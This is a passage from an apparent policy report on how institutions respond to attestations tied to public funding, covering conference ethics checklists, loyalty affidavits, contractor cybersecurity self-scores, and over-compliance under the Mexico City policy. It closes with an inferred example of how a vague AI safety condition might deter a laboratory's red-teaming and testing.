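Length is a rough measure, since a theorem may need only two sentences on its social consequences. But many statements were also vague. One paper mentioned that its method "brings risk" without elaborating, and others discussed only the effects on their own technical field. The closest thing to boilerplate that Ashurst and colleagues describe is that some authors closely followed the four points suggested in the conference's template. Ashurst and colleagues did not count how many statements shared the same text.

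Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. On average, words similar to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words similar to "negative" 3.6 times. Words for limitations appeared in 37% of statements. The researchers call this count a crude proxy, because an author can describe a benefit to medicine without using any such word. A separate team that read 300 of the statements closely also found that some authors left out negative effects or declared that there were none.

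The cause was probably lack of time and incentive more than bad faith. In a survey of NeurIPS authors, the vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. The official guidance was brief, and some authors may have confused the section with the "broader impacts" part of a grant application, which is meant to advertise benefits.

Still, 75% of theory papers included a statement although their authors could easily have opted out. In the survey, 16% of respondents had sought outside help, and some supporters of the rule most valued the thinking it required. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. OpenAI might have done this work without the rule. The statements were public,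 so outsiders could judge the requirement within a year, whereas NSF's inspectors had to write to each university for its plan.

### The checklist that replaced the statement

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. Its programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist covered reproducibility, ethics and social effects, and one question was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative impacts. NeurIPS told authors that answering "no" or "n/a" was generally not grounds for rejection. But the conference strengthened its ethics review at the same time. Reviewers that year accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds.

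The conference still takes this approach. Its current instructions, reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on nuclear fusion, state that a paper without the checklist will be rejected without review, but that answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors therefore have a strong reason to include the checklist and a much weaker one to change the research it describes. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that such checklists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. It proposes collecting ethics statements a week before the full paper, so that authors do not write them as an afterthought.

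The best figures on how researchers fill in such checklists come from another conference, EMNLP, which specialises in language technology and published its 2025 checklists. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. Authors must explain a "no" answer to certain questions, but in the main track 45% of these explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, the answers contradicted each other. For example, an author might say that the paper used no datasets, code or models and then say that it documented them.

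Jinnath and Zhao admit that ten words can be enough, and a paper on grammar may carry no risk worth discussing. The contradictions are harder to excuse because they suggest that some authors did not read the questions properly. Some "yes" answers were also unreliable. Some authors cited their limitations section as proof that they had discussed risks, when it covered only technical shortcomings. An earlier study of 10,405 submissions to language-technology conferences found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may only mean that careful researchers write better papers, but an author who knew of the pattern would have a reason to tick "yes".

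### After the reviewers lose their hold

None of these studies shows whether the researchers later changed what they did. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) came closer by following papers at a third AI conference, ICLR, where reviewers can flag an ethical concern. Authors usually respond while the reviewers can still change their scores. If the conference rejects the paper, those reviewers lose their influence over it, and the authors can submit it elsewhere.

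The researchers searched ICLR's public reviews and found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They looked for later versions of these papers, confirmed 446 by reading each pair, and compared the part of the work that the reviewer had questioned. They saw no relevant change in 217 cases, and mainly changes to the description or discussion of the work in another 153. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had changes to methods or procedures, such as removing people's names from a dataset, asking for consent or adding a safety evaluation.

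Researchers who read 25 of the review histories in full found that authors often conceded points to reviewers but left those concessions out of the later paper. One author told them that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". But only 3 of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, so the interviewees' views may not be typical.

The 17% figure could understate or overstate the flags' effect. The sample would not include authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and some of the 76 might have changed their methods anyway. The study also had no comparison group of papers without flags. An ethics flag is a reviewer's objection rather than a statement the author signs, so the lesson applies to attestations only by analogy.

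Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before researchers collect their data. Stanford University has linked ethics review to research funding, which lets reviewers raise concerns before the work starts. A government that pays a grant in instalments or allocates computing time in stages keeps its influence for longer than a conference reviewer does. NSF had that advantage, but 11 of the 48 universities had no plan when its inspector general asked for one.

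## False statements and rearrangements to fit the wording

Most of the universities that certified ethics-training plans they did not have probably signed without checking. Other recipients have signed statements they allegedly knew were false. Some have changed a job title or a membership to make the statement true, without addressing what had worried the government. The clearest examples come from outside AI and involve American union leaders in the early Cold War and defence contractors who attest to their own cybersecurity.

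### The non-Communist affidavit

Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act in June 1947 to limit the power of labour unions. Section 9(h) restricted access to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that holds workplace elections and hears unions' complaints against employers. A union could use the Board only if each of its officers, and each officer of any national body it belonged to, had sworn an affidavit within the past year. The officer swore that he was not a member of the Communist Party or affiliated with it. He also swore that he did not believe in or support overthrowing the government by force, in much the same words that student borrowers used from 1958. A false affidavit could bring a $10,000 fine, prison or both.

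The section gave union members a reason to replace Communist officers, as Justice William O. Douglas explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Leedom v. International Union* (1956), but it did not forbid Communists to lead unions. If a Communist officer was afraid to sign, the union lost the Board's help until the members elected someone who could sign.

### Staying out and redefining "officer"

John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, refused to sign. His union could do without the Board's help because a coal strike put more pressure on mine owners than a complaint would. The steelworkers' union also refused at first and challenged the section in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1950.

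Weaker unions suffered more for not filing affidavits. According to Roll's *Challenging the New Deal's "Contemptible Neglect"*, all the national officers of the food and tobacco workers' union were Communists. More conservative unions began to recruit its members, often with the employers' support. A union without affidavits could not ask the Board for an election to settle who represented the workers.

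The Board's general counsel, Robert Denham, had decided that the top officers of the American Federation of Labor (AFL) must sign the oath before its member unions could use the Board. Lewis was an AFL vice-president, so his refusal could have shut out unions whose leaders were willing to sign. The Board overruled Denham in October 1947, on the second day of the AFL's convention in San Francisco. Time reported the decision as a blow to Lewis's plan to make defiance of the oath his battle cry.

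Rather than rely on the Board's ruling, the convention amended the AFL's constitution, over Lewis's furious opposition, to retitle the vice-presidents as members of the executive council. They governed the federation much as before but were no longer "officers", so only the president and the secretary-treasurer had to sign. Lewis took the miners out of the AFL that December.

The amendment became useful in 1951, when the Supreme Court rejected the Board's view and held that the officers of national federations did have to sign. Congress had never defined "officer". The Board applied the word only to posts that a union's constitution called offices, and the Court accepted this reading in 1956. A union could therefore amend its constitution to choose which of its leaders had to swear. The AFL's leaders were strongly anti-Communist, so their amendment probably hid no Communists, but a union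 with a Communist on its council could have used the same method.

### Leaving the party in order to sign

Several Communist union leaders resigned from the party and then signed. Maurice Travis, an officer of the Mine, Mill and Smelter Workers, announced in the union's newspaper in August 1949 that he had left the party so that he could sign, and made clear that his views had not changed. Ben Gold, the openly Communist president of the fur and leather workers, also announced his resignation and signed on 30 August 1950.

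If Travis had really left the party, his sworn statement about membership was true. But he had also sworn that he was not "affiliated" with the party and did not believe in violent revolution, and a resignation letter proves neither. Prosecutors argued that such resignations were shams. The leaders' defenders could reply that they had left the party, as the law required.

The Justice Department had trouble making convictions last:

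- A jury convicted Gold in 1954. In 1957 the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because an FBI agent had contacted jurors or their families, and the government dropped the case.
- Clinton Jencks, president of a Mine, Mill local in New Mexico, signed in April 1950, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court overturned his conviction in 1957 because his lawyers had not seen what the informers against him had told the FBI.
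- Travis's conviction fell in 1961 because prosecutors had tried him in Colorado, although the affidavits had gone to the Board in Washington.

At least one lesser-known official, in Ohio, lost his appeals. Courts reversed the better-known convictions because of how the government ran the trials. The reversals therefore do not show that the affidavits were true, but they do show how hard it is to prove that someone lied about an allegiance.

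### Could the Board look behind an affidavit?

The Board at first accepted every affidavit without asking whether it was true, as Congress had intended. The House and Senate had each passed a bill that made actual non-membership the test, which would have obliged the Board to investigate any officer whose honesty an employer challenged. Senator Robert Taft and his colleagues substituted a signed statement because investigations could have delayed union elections indefinitely. If the Board suspected a lie, it could refer the affidavit to the Justice Department.

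The Board later ordered some officers to swear to their affidavits again after they refused to tell grand juries whether the affidavits were true. A federal appeals court stopped this in 1953 (Rosenfeld, 1954, *Authority of National Labor Relations Board to Require Reaffirmation of Non-Communist Affidavit*). That November the Board announced that a conviction for a false affidavit would cancel any help the union had received because of that affidavit.

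Gold's and Travis's unions then tested the policy. After Gold's conviction, the Board told his union to explain why it should keep its rights if he stayed in office, and the members re-elected him. The Board's examiner found that Travis's members had known his affidavit was false and had kept electing him. In December 1956 the Supreme Court ruled for both unions. It held that the Board could check that an affidavit was on file but could not cut off a union because the affidavit was false, since Congress had provided only a criminal penalty for the officer who lied. Douglas thought it unfair to punish all of a union's members for an officer's lie when many might not know of it.

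The Board issued its complaint in Gold's case in February 1952, when his 1950 affidavit had expired and a newer one was in force. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Meat Cutters v. Labor Board* (1956), an appeals court presumed that a Communist in 1950 was still one in 1952. Judge Potter Stewart dissented because nobody had shown that the newer affidavit was false. An agency that pays an AI laboratory in 2027 would have the same problem if it could prove only that the laboratory had lied in its 2026 statement.

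### What the affidavits achieved

The section's supporters wanted Communists out of union leadership, and it had mixed success. Officers filed 232,000 affidavits in the four years to June 1951. The Board's chairman testified in March 1952 that it had referred only 55 to the Justice Department since 1947, or about one in 4,200. We can infer little from that figure about how many affidavits were false, because the Board did not check whether they were true.

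Communist-led unions did lose members to rivals, and in 1949 and 1950 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the AFL's main competitor, expelled 11 unions that it considered Communist-dominated. The affidavit made these unions easier to attack, but the Cold War had turned many members and employers against them anyway. Where the members liked a Communist leader, as in Gold's and Travis's unions, losing the Board's help did not make them replace him.

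Congress repealed the affidavit in 1959 and instead made it a crime for anyone who was a Communist, or had been one in the previous five years, to hold union office. Three years later, it also replaced the student-loan affidavit's question about belief with a ban based on membership. The Supreme Court struck down the union ban in 1965.

### Self-scored cybersecurity

An inspector can check a computer network more easily than a union leader's beliefs. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sends its contractors sensitive but unclassified material such as engineering drawings. Anyone who holds it must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US standards institute, such as locking users out after repeated failed log-ins and scanning systems for viruses. When a company bids for a contract, it attests that it complies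 or will comply, and it may cover gaps with a plan to fix them.

Since late 2020, contractors under new contracts have also scored themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet. Its score can fall below zero. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to these scores because the contractors assess themselves.

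The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits of 29 contractors, which led to 116 recommendations. One audit examined the protection of the department's AI data at two contractors, which accounted for 14 of the recommendations. In all five audits, defence officials had no process for verifying that contractors met the cybersecurity requirements.

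Another of the five, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), looked at ten academic and research contractors. Five of the contractors did not use automated controls to restrict removable storage such as USB sticks. Four did not enforce strong passwords or a second log-in step, and four left long-unused accounts open. The auditors recommended checks on older contracts too. The official in charge of contracting policy disagreed, expecting a substantial administrative and financial burden.

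Twenty-nine contractors are too few to give a national rate. PubK, a news service on government contracts, reported a broader figure from John Ellis, a defence official, who said that only 25% of the companies his assessors had examined over several years were compliant. Those companies were not chosen at random either. Some failures also reflect how demanding the requirements are. Congress's audit office found that the Defense Department's own systems met only 78% of them, according to PubK's *DoD Itself Not Meeting CMMC Standards*.

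Defense contractors have become less confident in the cybersecurity scores they give themselves. In an August 2026 survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, 65% were highly confident in their self-assessment, down from 94% two years earlier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Only 1% considered themselves fully ready for an assessment. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that their self-assessed scores were rising. The doubt may be a good sign if companies have started to read the requirements more carefully.

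### Settlements over cybersecurity statements

In October 2021 the Justice Department began using the False Claims Act against contractors that misstated their cybersecurity. It has settled with universities as well as companies:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing controls, and misstated dates for fixing them |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | A self-score far above the real one |
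| Raytheon, RTX and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Missing controls on a system used for 29 defence contracts |
| Georgia Tech | September 2025 | $875,000 | No antivirus software in one laboratory, and a false score |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | A false perfect score of 110 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Missing security plans and controls, and inaccurate assessments |

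MORSECORP's case comes closest to a plain lie. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant it had hired told it the score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

Georgia Tech's case was less clear. The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, and that the laboratory doing the work ran without antivirus software. The university replied that the research was open and involved no protected information, and that the government had told it the restrictions did not apply. Universities can argue this because the cybersecurity clause exempts fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish. The settlement did not resolve the dispute.

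Whistleblowers started both university cases. At Penn State, the whistleblower had been chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory. At Georgia Tech, two members of the cybersecurity staff sued. All three could compare the score with the network, which the contracting officers had not done.

Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations against the two ILC companies identified no cyberattack or breach. An AI developer that lied about a safety test could likewise face a claim before its model had harmed anyone.

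### Outside assessment

The Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, partly because it could not rely on contractors' self-reports. The present version has three levels. Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves every year. Those with more sensitive information assess themselves or hire an approved private assessor, depending on the contract, and government staff assess the few that hold the most critical information. The requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to become widespread a year later.

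On 13 July 2026 the department suspended that second phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and said there were too few assessors to do the work by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, the programme had authorised only 92 assessor organisations by December 2025. GovCon Wire reported that the Small Business Administration put the number of affected small firms above 100,000 and the cost as high as $600,000. But many of those firms would not have needed an outside assessor.

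The costs can be severe for a small firm. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said that preparing for and passing an assessment would cost it just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee. He did not want a lower standard. He and other witnesses complained that the government marked too much information as sensitive, which made companies protect material unnecessarily, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

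Outside assessors can also be unreliable. A 2025 inspector general's audit found that the Defense Department had not properly followed its own procedures for approving them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). A badly trained assessor could make a false score more credible.

The department has not dropped the underlying rules, so contractors still score themselves and government staff still examine some of them. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses about the programme, over half of which supported the pause. Most respondents were contractors who would have paid for the assessments. Davies wants a system that depends less on one-time inspections, which is reasonable because a network can change the day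 after an assessor leaves. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms, but the suspension was still in place at the November hearing.

Despite the pause, 78% of respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells assessments, were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. About one in five had delayed certification or slowed their work on it. Large contractors can require a certificate from their subcontractors whatever the department does.

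### Foreign ties and diversity programmes

Two other disputes of 2026 show how an institution can get into trouble over a statement without anyone setting out to lie.

Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it did not tell NASA and NSF about a climate scientist's positions at Chinese institutions. The settlement took effect on 31 August. Both agencies require universities to disclose foreign government support for the lead researchers on a grant. The department alleged that the scientist had reported the positions to the university every year since at least 2014. It also alleged that Ohio State learned in 2019 that he belonged to a Chinese government talent programme and did not tell the agencies until 2023. Ohio State admitted no wrongdoing. According to Higher Ed Dive, the university says it reported the ties voluntarily, cooperated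 throughout and repaid the grants involved.

In the invented chemistry case, the professor misled the research officer. According to the government, the Ohio State researcher had told the university much of the truth, but the information never reached the people who dealt with the agencies. The four years after 2019 are harder to explain as an oversight, although the university was investigating for part of that time.

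IBM settled in April 2026, and Deloitte in August, over statements that they obeyed anti-discrimination law. Deloitte agreed to pay $21.5 million to settle government allegations that it had set goals for the race and sex of its workforce, listed promotion candidates by race and sex, and limited some career programmes to particular groups. According to Mondaq, the allegations went back to 2017, long before the Justice Department began its campaign against such programmes, and relied on an equal-opportunity clause that had been in contracts for years.

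Supporters of the cases argue that the law had always forbidden employers to choose people by race or sex, so the companies' statements were false when they made them. Critics reply that the government reinterpreted an old clause. Many employers had understood their programmes as a way to prevent discrimination. The companies settled, so the government's theory had not been tested in court when last reported. Neither had a newer contract clause that declares compliance material to payment.

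The whistleblower in the Deloitte case was the American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group that campaigns against racial preferences. It sued with information from a former employee and received $4.3 million, a fifth of the settlement. An AI safety group could do the same if an engineer told it that a developer's attestation was false. A group that simply disliked the developer could also sue if the wording were loose enough to support its interpretation.

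### What a penalty can reach

A penalty for false statements can deter a company like MORSECORP, which had its consultant's figure but left a much higher one on file. It is less effective at an institution whose signer doesn't know the facts. Ohio State needed its grants staff to see what its researchers had already disclosed.

The AFL could not be penalized, because its statement was true once it had changed its constitution. If an agency gave a developer computing time on condition that the developer's "released models" had passed a safety test, the developer could call its next model a "research preview" and let a million people use it, or have a sister company release it. Unless the agency had defined "released" and included affiliates, it would have no false statement to take to court.

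Some rearrangements improve security, though. A defence contractor can move all its sensitive drawings into one small, secure system, so that the 110 requirements no longer cover the rest of its network. This cuts its costs a great deal and leaves fewer places for a spy to steal them. An AI developer that kept its pathogen data on one isolated machine would similarly lower the risk. But if it instead moved the data to an affiliate that had signed nothing, it could truthfully attest that it held none without making the data any safer.

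## Giving up more than the wording requires

Some recipients over-comply, dropping lawful work that a condition does not forbid because they fear an official might read the condition more broadly than they do. Vague wording and a severe penalty make this likely, especially when nobody will say in advance whether a particular activity is allowed. For a fee, the US tax agency will tell a taxpayer how it would treat a planned transaction, but a charity or laboratory that signs a grant condition often has only general guidance and its own lawyer's opinion.

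In the invented example, vague wording cost an honest laboratory $900,000 in expected penalties. If the laboratory could remove that risk by cancelling a lawful project worth $500,000 to it, cancelling would make sense for the laboratory even if the project were worth $5 million to other people. The agency would probably never find out, because cancelling a project does not make any signed statement false.

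### The Mexico City policy

The best evidence of over-compliance comes from foreign aid. In 1984, at a United Nations conference in Mexico City, the Reagan administration announced that foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs) would have to agree not to perform or actively promote abortion as a method of family planning in order to receive US family planning money. The promise covers work that other donors pay for, but it makes exceptions for rape, incest and danger to the woman's life. Since then, Democratic presidents have lifted the policy and Republican presidents have restored it.

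Supporters of the Mexico City policy do not want American taxpayers to help organisations that provide abortions. They can argue that a grant for contraceptives frees an organisation's other money for abortion. Opponents call the policy the "global gag rule" because it also restricts what health workers tell patients and what groups say to lawmakers. In 2017 President Trump extended it to nearly all US global health aid, including programmes for HIV and malaria.

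Few organisations refused the policy's terms. *Global Health Assistance* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that agencies applied the policy to 1,309 awards between May 2017 and September 2018, with about $12 billion still to commit. NGOs declined 54 awards, 7 made directly by the government and 47 made through another recipient. The declined awards had about $153 million left in planned funding, a little over 1% of the $12 billion. Two large British-based family planning organisations, now called MSI Reproductive Choices and the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), accounted for about $79 million of that $153 million. Their affiliates declined 26 of the 47 indirect awards.

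The dollar figures are estimates, partly because some awards state a maximum value that the government might never have paid. The count covers only awards already active when the policy began, so it leaves out organisations that later decided not to apply. A government review published by USAID, the US foreign aid agency, similarly found 8 refusals among 1,340 direct recipients.

The government could give declined money to other organisations. *GAO Report on Expanded Mexico City Policy Reveals Abortion Creep*, from C-Fam, a group that opposes abortion, argues that this was part of the policy's purpose, because earlier administrations had let a few abortion providers dominate the funding. USAID and its partners did fill most of the gaps, but not always quickly. MSI said that abortion was illegal in Senegal and that its US-funded work there did not involve it, but the local affiliate still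 declined the money because it belonged to MSI. One project there then had gaps in its mobile family planning clinics for seven to eight months.

### Permitted services that stopped

Ten of the 55 studies reviewed in GAO's *International Family Planning Assistance* (2022) found that organisations that signed had reduced services because they were confused about the rules or afraid of losing funding. One study of US-funded HIV programmes in several countries reported cuts to services and advocacy unrelated to abortion. It also noted earlier evidence that organisations had stopped offering emergency contraception, which the policy allowed.

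The clearest case is Nepal, where representatives of three organisations that had signed told researchers that they made no abortion referrals at all, even for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, because they feared losing their US funding. The researchers could not tell whether the organisations were being deliberately cautious or did not fully know the rules.

USAID trained staff and recipients on the policy and issued detailed questions and answers in September 2018 and October 2019, the first more than a year after the policy took effect. But official explanations could make the rules stricter. In March 2019 the Secretary of State clarified that signers could not give money from any source, for any purpose, to another foreign NGO that performed or promoted abortion. An organisation that had relied on a narrower reading would have had to change its plans, so organisations had some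 reason to give up more than the wording required.

Direct recipients also had to pass the condition on to foreign NGOs they funded. The government could hold the recipients liable if those NGOs broke it, so they had a reason to prefer cautious partners. USAID officials thought that organisations outside family planning, such as HIV groups, were less prepared for the policy because many had never worked under it.

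The same behaviour had appeared decades earlier, when the policy covered much less money. *The impacts of the global gag rule on global health* (Mavodza, Goldman and Cooper, 2019) lists a 1990 study of 49 organisations in six countries that found self-censorship and over-caution. Its researchers interviewed people and inspected sites and documents. Much of the later evidence is weaker. Of the 43 works in the review, 34 are qualitative and 18 come from three organisations. The reviewers also worked with a group that opposes the policy. Still, USAID told GAO that its findings on how the policy worked in practice matched those of the government's own 2020 review.

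Some of the caution continued after the policy ended. President Biden lifted it in January 2021, and USAID changed its awards and notified recipients. That April, MSI said that other organisations still refused to work with it for fear of losing US money. In February 2022, MSI said that health officials in one country still thought it could not receive US-funded contraceptives. Some organisations also hesitated to include in long projects any group that had refused the policy's terms, because a later president might restore the policy, as happened in January 2025.

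### Abortion and contraception

Researchers have also tried to measure the policy's effect on women's health. *Investigating the early impact of the Trump Administration's Global Gag Rule*, a study of Uganda, explains that the policy could reduce services in two ways. Organisations that refuse to sign lose money, and organisations that sign may become afraid to provide other services. Only the second is over-compliance, and most of the statistical studies cannot separate its effect from that of lost funding.

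Bendavid, Avila and Miller (2011) compared African countries that were more and less exposed to the policy, using surveys of about 261,000 women in 20 countries from 1994 to 2008. After the policy returned in 2001, the odds that a woman reported an abortion rose about two and a half times as much in the more exposed countries. Brooks, Bendavid and Miller (2019), in *United States Aid Policy and Induced Abortion in Sub-Saharan Africa*, repeated the comparison with 743,691 women in 26 countries under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama. In their own summary of the research, *How US government restrictions on foreign aid for abortion services backfired*, Miller, Bendavid and Brooks (2019) report that while the policy was in force, contraceptive use fell by 14%, pregnancies rose by 12% and abortions rose by 40% in the countries that relied most on US family planning aid. The trends reversed when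 the policy ended, which makes a coincidence less likely, since any other cause would have had to come and go with the policy.

USAID called the 2019 study flawed, saying that the abortion data were poor, that a country's share of US aid was a crude measure of the policy's effect, and that some countries in the sample received little or no such aid. The researchers replied that they had adjusted for these problems where they could, and that women under-report abortions, so the real effect was probably larger. That reply is persuasive only if under-reporting did not change with the policy. C-Fam's *Critics Question New Study Asserting U.S. Policy Increases Abortion in Africa* also disputes the study's account. Another study that GAO describes found more abortions in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa but fewer in Eastern Europe and Asia.

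A 2023 study by Brooks, Gunther and colleagues came closer to measuring over-compliance because it covered health facilities as well as women in eight African countries. Facilities offered fewer family planning services under the expanded policy, including emergency contraception. Women were less likely to use contraception and more likely to have given birth recently. Since signers could lawfully provide emergency contraception, fear may explain some of the decline in services, but a facility could also have lost a supplier that refused to sign. C-Fam's *International abortion groups will fail women given the choice* (2024) blames the organisations that turn down the money.

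The Uganda study found no immediate change in the supply of long-acting contraceptives, mobile outreach or quality of care, though some facilities had fewer community health workers. Its researchers thought the lack of change might be due to the short time since the policy began.

### The 2026 extension

The State Department issued three rules in January 2026, which took effect on 26 February. Besides abortion, they restrict work the government regards as promoting "gender ideology" or discriminatory DEI practices. The table shows how much the policy has widened.

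| Version | Who must accept it | Aid covered | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Foreign NGOs | Family planning, about $600 million a year in the 2000s | Abortion |
| 2017 | Foreign NGOs | Nearly all global health aid, more than $7 billion a year | Abortion |
| 2026 | Also US organisations, international bodies and foreign governments | Non-military foreign aid, about $30 billion a year | Abortion, "gender ideology" and DEI |

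C-Fam welcomed the rules for closing loopholes that had let money continue to reach abortion providers through humanitarian programmes, US organisations and international bodies. Think Global Health's *Expanding the Mexico City Policy Undermines Global Health* criticises the new subjects as "difficult to operationalize". The restrictions apply even to work that another donor pays for, according to Devex's *Costly and restrictive requirements of health aid policy changes* (2026). KFF's *The Mexico City Policy* reports that the State Department plans to work with other agencies that give foreign aid, so the rules may expand again.

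It is too early to measure the effects, but the earlier evidence suggests that over-compliance will increase. Many more organisations are signing for the first time. Some signers misjudged the limits on abortion referrals, and it is harder to tell a lawful diversity programme from a forbidden one.

### The pledge against prostitution

A 2003 US law on HIV funding set conditions on what recipients believe as well as what they do. It barred money for any organisation without "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking". Its supporters saw prostitution as harmful to women and did not want US money to help legitimise it. But many HIV programmes depend on the trust of sex workers, who are at high risk of infection.

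Brazil refused the pledge in May 2005 and turned down about $40 million for HIV prevention. Sex workers helped design and run the country's AIDS policy, and Pedro Chequer, who directed its national programme, asked, "How could we ask prostitutes to take a position against themselves?" A national government could pay for prevention from its own budget more easily than a small charity could.

There is little evidence on recipients that did not refuse. *The US Anti-Prostitution Pledge*, whose researchers found few published studies, attributes the closure of the Lotus Project in Svay Pak, Cambodia, to changes in policy. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, had offered sex workers there health care and English and computer lessons, but gave up the project within two years of starting it. In *An analysis of the implementation of PEPFAR's anti-prostitution pledge*, Ditmore and Allman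 (2013) describe organisations that struggled with unclear guidelines on what the clause allowed. They combined several cases into one narrative, so readers cannot tell how many organisations cut services or compare them with others that did not.

Services did not shrink everywhere. Clinics for sex workers in South Africa, which began in Johannesburg in the 1990s, spread widely with the help of US HIV money, according to *Demanding solidarity, not salvation*. The organisations running them had to pledge opposition to prostitution while serving sex workers, and some organisations treated the pledge as a formality. The US Supreme Court freed American organisations from the pledge in 2013, but foreign ones remained bound by it.

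### Caution in American universities

The Cold War oaths raised the same concern about teaching. In the spring of 1955, interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges for the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens, who published the results as *The Academic Mind* in 1958. The survey measured "apprehension" by asking teachers about their worries and precautions, such as whether they feared that a political opinion might affect their jobs and whether they had become more careful about the reading they recommended to students.

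Nearly half the teachers counted as apprehensive by this measure. Lazarsfeld and Thielens concluded that apprehension was widespread but rarely paralysing, because many worried teachers continued to defend unpopular views. A teacher could score as apprehensive without having changed any lectures, so the figure does not mean that half of all teachers censored themselves.

The survey cannot show how much of this apprehension came from oaths. Congressional committees were questioning professors in the same years, the FBI was making inquiries, and trustees and local newspapers were attacking teachers by name. A teacher who dropped Marx from a reading list in 1955 might have done so because of an oath, a neighbour or a colleague's dismissal. Interviewers spoke to each teacher only once, so there is no earlier measurement to compare with. They also missed people who had already lost their jobs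 or left teaching.

### A laboratory that "does no dangerous work"

No study has measured over-compliance with an AI safety attestation, so the following is inferred from these cases. Suppose the invented university had to state that its chemistry group "does no dangerous work". The group also has to test whether its model helps people make toxic agents. The tester must ask the model about poisons and know which answers are right. The research officer might count the test as dangerous work and tell the professor to cancel it, and the condition would then have prevented a safety check.

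Red-teaming, deliberately attacking a model to find out how it can cause harm, carries the same risk. A successful red team has a record of the model giving dangerous help, and a cautious lawyer may not want that record to exist. Research on hazardous capabilities is just as exposed, for example when researchers train a small model to deceive them so they can learn to detect deception. The laboratory might also stop publishing attacks that work, leaving other developers to discover the same weaknesses themselves. Just as some aid groups avoided MSI, laboratories might avoid outside testers who specialise in dangerous capabilities.

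Some of this caution could be useful. A paper explaining how to get pathogen designs out of a model may help attackers more than defenders, and a government might prefer that a laboratory not publish it. University groups and small companies signing for the first time seem more likely than frontier developers to overreact, as the HIV groups apparently did. Frontier developers have commercial reasons to test their models, and their lawyers can argue with an agency about wording.

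The effect would depend largely on whether the statement covered the whole organisation or only its government-funded work. The Mexico City policy and the prostitution pledge both covered the whole organisation, so signers could not move the disputed work to another donor's budget. A university that stated only that it would not use its public computing hours to train models on pathogen data could continue lawful research of that kind on its own machines. If it instead stated that it "does no dangerous work", it would have to worry that research in any laboratory on campus might make the statement false.

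## Legal limits on conditions attached to public money

A university that objected to stating that it "does no dangerous work" could refuse to sign or ask a court to strike the condition down. American courts start from the rule that the government may choose what it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. This rule is part of the wider doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government may not make people give up a constitutional right to get a grant, even though nobody has a right to the grant itself. Courts developed the rule in disputes about loyalty, military recruiting, prostitution and diversity programmes, so it applies to AI safety only by analogy.

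The government has a great deal of control over how money is used within a programme it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred clinics in a federal family planning programme from counselling patients about abortion. By five votes to four, it held that the government had only declined to pay for that advice, which the clinics could still give in a separate project with other money. An agency that funds a study of AI safety could likewise stop the researchers from spending the grant on a campaign for AI regulation.

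### Speiser and the burden of proof

A county assessor denied Lawrence Speiser, a veteran, a small property-tax exemption because he refused California's loyalty oath. The oath required him to swear that he did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government or support for a foreign government against the United States in a war. California's highest court upheld the denial, but in 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled for Speiser by seven votes to one.

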